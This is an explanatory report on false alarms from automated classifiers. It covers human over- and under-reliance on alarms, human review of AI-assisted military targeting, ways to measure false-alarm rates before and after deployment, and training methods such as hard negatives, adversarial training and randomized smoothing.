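People who work with an unreliable alarm can make two opposite mistakes. One is to ignore it or respond late, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Hospital staff use the term alarm fatigue when people stop paying attention because so many alarms sound. The other mistake is to accept what the machine reports without checking it, which researchers call automation bias. Automation bias can cause misses as well as false alarms, because someone who trusts the alarm may stop looking while it is silent. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) gives operators who fail to react as an example of apparent over-reliance on a computer.

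Which mistake people make depends on how often the alarm is wrong, how busy and hurried they are, and whether they can see the evidence behind it. The same person can make both mistakes with the same alarm.

### Answering as many alarms as seem real

In the simplest case, people know roughly how often an alarm is right but can't check it. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested this case experimentally in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. About 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real, a habit known as probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to either all the alarms or none.

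Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real works badly if nothing distinguishes a real alarm from a false one. Suppose 25% of alarms are real and the two kinds of error are equally bad. Someone who answers a random 25% of alarms makes the right choice 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5% of the time, while ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time. If missing a real alarm is far worse than answering a false one, the best policy is to answer every alarm, but matching leaves three-quarters of the real ones unanswered.

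When almost every alarm is false, matching is almost the same as ignoring them all. At the imaginary building where about one gun alarm in 1,050 is real, a guard who matched would answer about one alarm in 1,050 on average, and would have a 9% chance of answering at least one of the 95 real alarms in 1,000 days. People may not match as closely when real alarms are this rare, though, and a real guard can usually look at the visitor before deciding.

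### An alarm that did more harm than good

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms or misses do more damage. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a gauge for system failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and checking it took mental arithmetic. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of them with a failure.

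One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The last group's alarm never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real alarms among all alarms | None raised | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
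| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Score for telling failures from normal readings | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

In the last row, a score of 0 means guessing, and higher is better. Students whose alarm often went off falsely did worse than students with no alarm and took more than twice as long to report a failure. The alarm that often missed failures made no clear difference to either measure.

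The students who got many false alarms still agreed with 93% of the real ones, but they responded late, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also agreed with 35% of the false ones, even though the gauge was on the same screen.

Students whose alarm often missed failures kept watching the gauge and caught 95% of the failures that the alarm missed. When the alarm sounded, they knew it was right and responded in 0.37 seconds.

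Students with the false-alarm-prone system handled the joystick worse than those with the perfect alarm, even during silent periods. In theory, an alarm that never misses should let people relax while it is silent, however often it sounds falsely. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people lose trust in the whole system, even when it is silent. The frequent interruptions might also have disrupted the joystick task.

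The experiment was small, with eight students in each group, and failures occurred in half the trials. Even the bad alarm was right 56% of the time, far better than the sepsis alerts or school scanners described earlier. The results show that false alarms can make people perform worse than they would unaided, but not how people behave after months of alarms that are almost never real.

### Busy pilots and attentive controllers

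Ignoring alarms can be a reasonable way to cope with a heavy workload. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found that as false alerts became more common, student pilots complied with alerts less but did better on their main task. Dixon's students did worse on both tasks, perhaps because they kept checking the gauge instead of ignoring the alarm. A pilot who stops checking has more attention for flying but may miss a real alert.

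Air traffic controllers seem to avoid much of this problem. Their software raises a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar recordings of 497 alerts from five American facilities and judged 47% of them false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft were no more likely to come too close. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

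That last finding probably explains the others. Controllers watch the aircraft on radar all the time, so an alert backs up a judgment they are already making, and they can usually tell whether it is false without extra work. A guard who monitors hundreds of cameras has not been watching the scene before the alarm sounds, so he has to investigate each alarm from scratch.

The study is still weak evidence that controllers are immune to the cry-wolf effect. It compared different facilities instead of changing the false-alert rate at one of them. Only about 260 of the alerts were true, or roughly 50 per facility, so it could easily have missed a small increase in ignored alerts. About half the alerts were true, which gave controllers good reason to keep taking them seriously.

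Other counts of air traffic alerts are less favourable. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route facilities were nuisances. The estimates relied partly on whether and when controllers responded, so a real alert that a controller wrongly ignored might have counted as a nuisance. They are therefore a poor test of the cry-wolf effect.

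The most extreme case comes from West Africa. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of the 315 conflict alerts in one airspace over 11 months to be false. Controllers there got about one false alert a day and a real one every five or six months. If false alarms ever cause controllers to stop responding, it should happen there, but two real alerts are too few to show whether it did.

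### Taking the machine's word for it

Automation bias is more likely when an alarm is usually right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite in the West Point study described below, found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People may therefore accept a larger share of a better classifier's mistakes, but the classifier can still be worth having because it makes fewer of them. If its errors fell from 20% of cases to 2%, while the share that people accepted rose from 10% to 30%, accepted errors would fall from 2% of cases to 0.6%.

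Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people follow a machine when identifying military aircraft. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to distinguish friendly from enemy planes by features such as tail shape, practised five times, and then judged ten more pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, after giving an initial answer, they got a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

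People with the least experience and knowledge of AI changed their answer about 20% of the time after AI advice. The figure rose to 25% for people who knew a little more, then fell to 16% for those who knew the most. A little familiarity with AI may make people overestimate it. The researchers randomly made some of the advice right and some wrong, so a changed answer could be an improvement. The percentages therefore measure willingness to follow advice, only part of which is automation bias.

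Participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the plane. This fits the idea that time pressure and missing evidence make people rely on the automated aid. But the harder rounds always came last, so tiredness could have contributed. Also, when a key feature is hidden, following a well-tested aid may be the best choice.

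In May 2025, researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which people could work out the right answer from the picture.

When the AI's advice was wrong, civilians switched to it about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The rates across all rounds with AI advice were lower, at 9.0% for civilians and 3.9% for cadets, because the AI was right in about half of those rounds. Both sets of figures leave out people who had already picked the wrong answer and saw the AI confirm it.

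The cadets also paid more attention to how reliable the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested as when told it was still in training. The description made almost no difference to the civilians.

Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the study can't show that it does. The civilians came from nine countries and had taken the survey three years earlier. They were also right in only 52% of the practice rounds, which is close to chance, compared with 77% for the cadets, so many of them may have had no firm opinion to defend. Adjusting for practice scores reduces this problem but may not remove it.

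The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This is weak evidence of strong distrust of algorithms, because the figure counts everyone who kept their first answer when the AI was right, including people who had been right from the start.

### Does a human check make a false alarm harmless?

Companies and armed forces often respond to worries about false alarms by pointing out that a person checks the alarms. Some lawmakers want to require this. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, that would require a human to make the final decision whenever the military uses lethal force.

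A human check can stop a false alarm. In the West Point experiment, most people didn't switch to the AI's wrong answer. But the participants could see the plane, had no other task, and could overrule the AI with one click. A reviewer who lacks independent evidence, enough time or the authority to cancel may add little protection.

Evidence is independent if the classifier's mistake couldn't also have corrupted it. When false test data filled NORAD's screens in 1979, officers called the radar stations, which had detected nothing. At Minab, an outdated record labelled the school as a military building. The site passed several human reviews, but apparently nobody compared the label with recent images. Extra reviewers add little safety if they all read the same wrong record. A school security reviewer has partly independent evidence, because the image shows more than the label "gun" does. But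 a bag that looks like a gun to the software may also look like one to a person, especially a person who has just read the label.

Time was the main concern at a Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that they warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions. Someone who approves a recommendation without the information or time to challenge it isn't really checking it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, similarly argues that the speed and scale of these systems must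 stay within what their users can mentally handle.

Arithmetic supports the witnesses. If all 20 people in a targeting cell did nothing but review the 1,000 decisions an hour that Army leaders hope for, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. Spending ten minutes on each decision would take about 167 people.

Giving reviewers more time wouldn't help if the rules told them to accept the machine's answer. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that searches for suspected fighters in Gaza, said officers had only seconds to approve each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders' policy was responsible, and training officers to resist automation bias would have changed little. Horowitz and Kahn describe something similar in the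 Patriot accidents of 2003, where established practice favoured the automatic settings.

The authority to cancel an alarm does little good if someone who might act on the alarm overlooks the cancellation, as the principal did at Kenwood High School. The bill in Congress addresses who makes the final decision, but a good check depends just as much on what that person knows. *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent to Congress by the advocacy group ARI, therefore asks that the person approving a strike have enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment.

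The military responds that AI improves human decisions. In March 2026, Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI tools help leaders sift through data and "make smarter decisions faster", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). Cooper gave no error rates, but analysts in the Army's 2021 test did better with AI than alone, which supports his claim.

People can also do harm by overruling a machine. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

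The witnesses and the military could both be right. In the Army's test, analysts still had about an hour to examine the places the AI had marked. If commanders use the time AI saves to approve more targets, each target may get less scrutiny than before. We can't tell from the test how accurate the analysts would be then.

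## How can false alarms be measured before and after deployment?

How people treat alarms depends on how often the alarms are false, so an operator should measure this before relying on a classifier and keep measuring it afterwards. The operator can make some of these measurements with little effort using recorded data. Others require running the classifier on site, first without anyone acting on its alarms and then in normal use.

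### What to count

Guards notice how many false alarms they get per shift rather than the error rate per frame, so testers need a unit that matches the work, such as false alarms per camera-day (one camera running for one day), per flight hour or per thousand people screened. For example, the security camera that wrongly flagged one harmless frame in 10,000 averages 8.6 wrongly flagged frames per camera-day.

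Overall accuracy hides false alarms because nearly all inputs are harmless. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), a specification from two international standards bodies, warns that accuracy alone can mislead when one category is much more common than the others.

The tester must also decide what counts as one alarm. If the classifier flags a coat on a hook in 90 frames in a row, the guard deals with one incident, so it makes sense to merge detections from the same camera within, say, five minutes. The tester should choose this window before the test, because a longer one reduces the count without improving the classifier.

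### Realistic harmless inputs

ISO/IEC requires that test data share no samples with the training data, and says the test data should represent the system's intended use. Even different samples can be too similar. In the specification's example, a model meant to recognise native Spanish speakers can instead recognise a particular person whose recordings appear in both the training and test data. Video has a similar problem because two frames a second apart are nearly the same picture, so a camera test should use buildings that don't appear in the training data.

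The specification also warns that a classifier can learn how the data was collected, such as how sharp the pictures are, instead of what the pictures show. If a weapons test used studio photographs for guns and corridor camera images for harmless scenes, false alarms could look much rarer than they would be in a school.

Testers need two collections of harmless inputs. Weeks of ordinary footage, including nights, rain and school plays, show how often false alarms occur. Lookalikes, such as phones, umbrellas and clarinets held like rifles, show what causes them. Mixing the two collections would give a false alarm rate that doesn't apply to any real building. Testers can instead multiply the rate at which the classifier flags each lookalike by how often that object appears. If it flags 10% of clarinets and 20 students a day carry one past a camera, the school can expect about two false alarms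 a day from clarinets.

### How many clean days are enough?

A test with no false alarms doesn't prove that the rate is zero. Let p be the chance of a false alarm on one camera-day. If the days are independent, the chance of n clean days in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, the limit is:

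p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons who report operations without complications. If no event occurs in n trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, provided n is above about 30. To show that a system gives fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 camera-days, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 camera-days without a false alarm, for example 100 cameras for 30 days. The two-sided interval that the University of York explains would require about 3,700.

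If false alarms do occur, the test has to be longer to support the same claim:

| False alarms during the test | Camera-days needed to show fewer than one per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

A good system will often fail a short test that allows no false alarms. If a system's true rate is one false alarm per 3,000 camera-days, a third of the maximum allowed rate, it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 camera-days without one. The same system would have an 86% chance of passing a test of 10,500 camera-days that allowed up to five false alarms.

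### Why more frames don't help much

Counting frames instead of days does not shorten the test. One clean day at one frame a second gives 86,400 clean frames, so the 3/n rule puts the upper limit at one wrongly flagged frame in 28,800, which still allows three a day.

Even that limit assumes that frames are independent, and successive video frames aren't. Days from the same camera are also correlated, because the same coat hook is in view every morning. A rough correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per camera and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With 30 days per camera and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9. The 3,000 camera-days are then equivalent to about 770 independent ones, which is only enough to show that the rate is below about one false alarm per 260 camera-days.

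Adding cameras therefore helps more than adding days. But 100 cameras tested only in July are never exposed to the low winter sun, and no formula can correct for that.

When a test does produce errors, testers can account for correlation by resampling whole groups. Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TIVS*, tested a model that answers questions about pictures, using 192 questions on 32 images. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random sets of images, keeping all the questions about each image together. This method fails if the test produces no errors, because every resample also contains none.

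### Testing for instability

A tester can measure instability by altering inputs slightly and recording how often the classifier's decision changes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) used six mild changes: rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. A tester should apply each change separately, unlike in the Air Force's missile test, and at several strengths. Rotating a picture doesn't reproduce a new viewing angle, so the tester also has to film the objects again from other positions.

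*Exploring Credibility Scoring Metrics of Perception Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that noise and blur of varying strength changed the labels assigned by the object detector YOLOv3 about 18% of the time. Blur had more effect than noise.

Testers can't tell from the flip rate alone whether a classifier is unstable or its threshold is badly placed, because decisions also flip easily when scores are close to the threshold. They should record how far the scores move as well as whether the decisions change. They can also check by recalculating the flip rate at several thresholds.

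In an invented example, two models score the same on an accuracy test. Each classifies 1,000 harmless images before and after a slight blur.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms before the blur | 50 | 50 |
| False alarms after the blur | 50 | 50 |
| Images that start to raise an alarm | 5 | 45 |
| Images that stop raising an alarm | 5 | 45 |
| Flip rate | 1% | 9% |
| Images with a false alarm in either version | 55 | 95 |

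Both models are 95% accurate each time. But if a camera captured each scene both sharp and slightly blurred, and either frame could set off the alarm, model B would give false alarms on nearly twice as many scenes as model A. Model A's errors are also easier to investigate, because the same images keep causing them.

Qiao and colleagues found the same pattern on a small scale. Shuffling the order of the image features inside their model left its accuracy at 78.1% on 64 yes-or-no questions, but two right answers became wrong and two wrong answers became right. In the larger test of 192 questions, rounding the features to 8 bits lowered accuracy by half a percentage point but changed 3.65% of the answers. Developers use similar rounding to run models on cheaper hardware, so they should repeat the flip test after rounding.

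Retraining a model can also change its decision on the same input. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) proposes fitting a model several times and measuring, for each patient, what share of model pairs disagree at a fixed threshold. If seven of ten models flag a patient and three don't, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 47%, so whether that patient triggers an alarm depends heavily on which version the hospital installed.

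A low flip rate doesn't mean that a classifier is usually right. Kalita and Singh found that models trained on retinal scans made many wrong predictions that stayed the same through all the mild changes. On ordinary images, the models' plain confidence was better than the stability check at identifying mistakes, and the check took 8 to 15 times as much computing. Flip tests can find instability, but testers still need correctly labelled images to count false alarms.

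### Searching for the worst change

Testing a classifier with random changes to its inputs measures how often ordinary disturbances flip a decision, but it almost never finds the most harmful change. A worst-case test searches for that change, as researchers do when they make adversarial examples. For an alarm system, the test should search for changes that make a harmless input trigger an alarm and for changes that stop a dangerous input from triggering one.

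This kind of test can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in confidence scores. When Kalita and Singh allowed changes of up to 2 steps out of 255, the classifier tended to be more confident about altered pictures than about the originals. Using confidence to tell the two apart gave an area under the curve of 0.37, which is worse than guessing. Checking whether the classifier's decisions stayed the same after mild changes gave 0.83. An attacker who knew about this check could evade it, but far fewer of the attacks then fooled the classifier. Testers should therefore assume that an attacker knows about the defence.

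A worst-case search that finds no errors doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, because a better search might find some. Since these searches also don't show how often an error would happen by chance, they matter most for systems that an enemy has good reason to fool, such as military radar.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the classifier runs on live data and records its alarms, but nobody acts on them. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which had an obstruction that would need surgery. Doctors treated the patients without seeing the predictions, and the researchers later checked who had surgery.

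| Test | Area under the ROC curve | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images held back from the original collection | 0.90 | 92% | 31% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| Same images, after correcting the file format | 0.84–0.85 | 98–99% | 68–74% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91–0.92 | 97–99% | 46–48% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged all 523 kidneys, including 387 without an obstruction. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before running the model recovered most of its ability to rank patients. The researchers had suspected the new patients' ages or the side of the affected kidney, but adjusting for these barely helped.

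The area under the curve recovered fully in the second trial, but the false-alarm rate was still about one and a half times the original. The researchers had set the threshold to detect 90% of obstructions, but it now detected at least 97%. The threshold was probably too low for the new images, so raising it might have removed some of the false alarms.

How reliably a silent trial measures false alarms depends on how well someone checks what was really there. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published examples from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures such as the area under the curve, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against what clinicians found on site.

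A school could run gun-detection software silently for a month while reviewers label every detection and nobody calls the police. This would measure the classifier's false alarms fairly well but show little about how staff respond to an alert. The trial would also probably include no real guns.

### Planted threats and cancelled alarms

Testers can fill the second gap by sending staff past the cameras or through the scanner with replica weapons, at times the reviewers don't know. If the system detects all 60 replicas in a test, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 5% for its miss rate, provided the trials differ enough to count as independent. Baltimore's schools could use this method to estimate what share of weapons their scanners miss. Staff can also carry harmless lookalikes to test both the classifier and the people who review its alarms.

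These tests can be dangerous because people may mistake them for the real thing, as happened with NORAD's test data in 1979. Anyone who might respond with force to a replica gun has to know about the test, or the alert has to stop before it reaches them. Either way, the test can't show how the armed response would work.

In normal use, operators should log every alarm, including those that reviewers cancel. Suppose a classifier raises 1,000 false alarms a month and reviewers cancel 990 of them. The school hears about only ten, and a log of police calls would understate the classifier's false alarms by a factor of 100. If the reviewers became tired or overworked, the school could suddenly face many more.

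A useful alarm log records the image, the frames before and after it, the score, each person's decision and the time. A cancelled alarm may not have been false, so someone else should recheck a sample of the cancellations. The log also doesn't include threats the classifier missed, so operators need to plant test threats or check random samples of the footage that raised no alarm.

### Watching for drift

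Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the inputs, or in how well the classifier handles them, after installation. Even without knowing which alarms are real, operators can watch for some kinds of drift by tracking the share of inputs flagged, the spread of scores and basic input properties such as brightness and file type. Operators doing this would have seen immediately that the kidney model was flagging everyone.

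Smaller changes in the false-alarm rate are harder to detect. Suppose a building normally has ten false alarms a week, and the operator investigates any week with 20 or more. Random variation alone would trigger an investigation about once in five and a half years. But if the true rate rose to 12 a week, the operator would take almost a year on average to notice. Monitoring 100 such buildings separately would produce a false warning of an increase about every three weeks. Adding up counts over several weeks would make small, lasting increases easier to detect.

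There is little settled guidance on measuring false alarms. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists detecting drift among the unsolved challenges. Participants in the institute's workshops said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, and that it was unclear what to do when a monitor finds something odd. The report focuses on generative AI but says its ideas are relevant to other machine learning.

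### What the standards require

IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), published in February, is the most relevant new standard for security cameras. It covers how to test and grade software that classifies objects or detects events such as intrusions and fires. Tests can include some of the conditions that cause false alarms, such as bad weather, partly hidden targets and camera shake. The standard's public summary gives no maximum false-alarm rate, but a buyer who wants one can write it into the contract. European countries have until April 2027 to adopt the standard and until April 2029 to withdraw conflicting national standards, according to the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026).

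The 2022 ISO/IEC specification covers classifiers in general and uses the usual definitions of a false alarm and the false-alarm rate. When one category is rare, it recommends plotting precision against detection rate rather than using the ROC curve. It specifies how to measure performance but does not set a required level. The US standard for automatic braking does set a pass mark for false activations, but only in two test situations.

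The scoping review found no formal guidelines on silent trials in hospitals. According to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, an international project, CANAIRI, is now writing some. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

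## Which changes to the model reduce false alarms?

The tests in the last section can show whether false alarms come from lookalikes, unstable scores or unfamiliar inputs. Each cause calls for a different change to the model.

| Change | What it corrects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training on harmless lookalikes | Steady false alarms at particular objects | Collecting and labelling the lookalikes |
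| Training on damaged images | Flips caused by blur, noise or compression | Often no help with other kinds of damage |
| Adversarial training | Flips caused by small worst-case changes | Lower ordinary accuracy and more computing |
| Randomized smoothing | The same flips, with a mathematical guarantee | Many runs per image and lower accuracy |
| Temperature scaling | Overstated confidence | Labelled data from the place of use |
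| Abstention | Forced decisions on doubtful or unfamiliar inputs | Undecided cases that need another check |

After these changes, most alarms from a classifier built to detect very rare events may still be false, because the changes don't make those events more common.

### Harmless lookalikes in the training data

If a gun detector keeps flagging phones, its developer can add pictures of phones to the training data, labeled as containing no weapon. The training data for the weapon detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* included pictures of 2,071 smartphones, banknotes, wallets and cards. The detector's developers credit these pictures for its high precision, but they give no figures for a detector trained without them, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

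A classifier learns little from most harmless pictures because it already gives them low scores. Developers therefore look for hard negatives, the harmless inputs with the highest scores. *MITE-Net* (2026), a system for finding tiny targets in 4K video, ranks background patches by score and trains on the top three for every real target.

Training can also penalise confident false alarms more heavily. A common penalty for giving a harmless pixel a score of p is −ln(1 − p). This is 2.3 for a score of 0.9 and 0.11 for a score of 0.1, so the first penalty is about 22 times the second. *Boosting Infrared Small Target Detection via Logit-Domain Contrast and Adaptive Shape Refinement* (2026) adds a penalty that multiplies this expression by a power of p. With p², the ratio would be about 1,800. Training then concentrates on high-scoring false alarms, which a higher threshold is least likely to remove.

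*From Points to Targets* (2026) found that averaging over only the hard pixels, rather than the whole image, sharply reduced false alarms. If 50 pixels cause false alarms in a 512 by 512 infrared image, averaging over the whole image dilutes their effect by a factor of more than 5,000.

Hard examples help most against the kind of lookalike they contain. *PERSIST* (2026) tested this with software that finds the cuts between shots in a video. Training on artificial hard examples reduced false alarms on real footage by 8%, from 2,665 to 2,447, at the same detection rate. A redesigned model that used no hard examples reduced them by 19%, to 2,147. On artificial test clips like those in the training data, the hard examples helped more than the redesign. A gun detector trained on studio pictures of phones might similarly improve less in a school corridor than in the studio.

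The *PERSIST* comparison used one training run for each model, so chance could explain part of the 8%. *Revisiting the Scale Loss Function and Gaussian-Shape Convolution* (2026) compared four versions of an infrared detector and concluded that random variation in training and the difficulty of the images explained their false-alarm differences better than the design change. Developers should therefore train each version several times before deciding that one is better.

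Extra training pictures can also stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. If it has learned to associate gravel with launchers, pictures of trucks on gravel would correct that, but the developer has to discover the cue first. Scharf and colleagues planted a false cue in a single background pixel of their radar images, and it stood out immediately on a map of how much the model relied on each pixel.

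*Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) proposes using a person's posture as well as the weapon's appearance, so that the detector can ignore gun-shaped objects in the background. This could cause false alarms when a harmless person is posed like a gunman, as may have happened with the student at Kenwood High School and the clarinet player in Florida.

Filtering a detector's output with hand-written rules is cruder than retraining it. In the surveillance study, rules about colour, size and confidence cut a fire detector's false-alarm rate on still images from 19.4% to 8.9%, but its detection rate fell from 89.7% to 53.6%. Sandireddy's YOLOv8n, apparently tested on the same 4,306 images, detected 95.7% of fires and raised false alarms on 2.4% of the images without fire. This comparison puts the rules at a slight disadvantage, because their designers meant them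 to work with a check over several video frames.

### Training on damaged and attacked images

Training on lookalikes doesn't stop small changes to an image from flipping a classifier's decision, so to handle everyday changes, developers also add blurred, noisy, shifted or compressed copies of the training images with the same labels. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) lists poor video quality among the causes of false positives, since a gun may fill only a tiny part of the frame. The Toronto kidney model, which flagged every kidney after the file format changed, might have kept working if its training images had included both formats.

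A model can overfit to the kinds of image corruption it trains on, as Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) note in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. A detector that has learned to handle artificial fog may still fail in glare, so developers should reserve some kinds of corruption for testing only.

Adversarial training prepares a model for the worst small change instead of a typical one. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) give the standard formula in *ARMOR*, a study of radar classifiers:

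minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ within ε of x ]

For each training image, the computer first searches for the change, within a fixed limit per pixel, that most increases the penalty for a wrong answer. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the penalty on that altered image, and repeats this process throughout training. In *ARMOR*, the search took ten steps per image, so training needed roughly eleven times as much computing as usual.

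Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained three networks this way on MSTAR, the public collection of radar images of military vehicles. The networks classified 92% to 98% of ordinary images correctly, and 75% to 84% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. The researchers didn't compare them with normally trained versions, so we can't tell how much accuracy they lost on ordinary images. On a harder collection of ship images, the same designs classified only 45% to 55% of ordinary images correctly, and 39% to 42% under attack.

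Other recent studies did measure the loss. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested two models that recognise where a photograph was taken. After three rounds of plain adversarial training, their accuracy on ordinary photographs had fallen by 9.5 and 6.9 percentage points, compared with 2.2 and 1.4 points under a gentler method. With further training, the gentler method raised accuracy under attack from zero to 47% and 55%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than 5 points. Plain training eventually reached slightly higher accuracy under attack, 56% and 58%, but reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs much more.

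*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises the usual explanation for this loss, which is that a model gives up useful evidence when it learns to ignore fragile patterns. The trade-off can vary, though. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), giving unaltered images more weight in training raised a large network's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs from 94.2% to 94.6% but lowered its accuracy under the largest attack from 48.3% to 46.6%. In a smaller network, the same adjustment improved both accuracies.

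### Voting over noisy copies

Adversarial training gives no proof that an attacker couldn't find a better attack. Randomized smoothing gives a proof for small changes, and it works with any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise to each. The noise has a standard deviation of σ, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.
2. Classify every copy.
3. Answer with the category that wins the most votes.
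4. Calculate the radius within which no change to the image can alter that answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the formula for the radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The winning category gets a share pA of the votes and the runner-up gets pB. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Since 90% of a bell curve lies below 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1:

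R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof is based on the least favourable classifier that would still produce these votes. With two categories, its boundary is a flat plane. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the original image must lie 1.28 standard deviations from the plane, which is a distance of 0.64 when the standard deviation is 0.5.

The true shares are unknown, so a guarantee has to use cautious estimates. If the model assigns 900 of 1,000 copies to the winning class, a 95% lower limit for pA is about 0.88, which reduces R to about 0.59. A camera that analysed one frame a second would need 1,000 classifications a second for this method.

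R is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A distance of 0.64 allows one pixel value to change by 163 steps out of 255. If every value in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels changed equally, each could change by less than half a step. Shifting a single sharp vertical edge sideways by one pixel produces a distance of about 12, if the edge is 200 pixels high and its contrast is half the brightness range. So the guarantee wouldn't cover a hillside camera shaking in the wind. It also wouldn't cover real fog or a radar image of a vehicle from a new angle.

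In a related criticism, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that such certificates don't yet make models secure. A certificate shows only that the model's answer is stable, so a false alarm can receive one.

Noise also makes images harder to classify. In Cohen and colleagues' 2019 tests on ImageNet, the best model at a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of ordinary images correctly, and the guarantee covered 49%. For a radius of 3, these figures fell to 44% and 12%.

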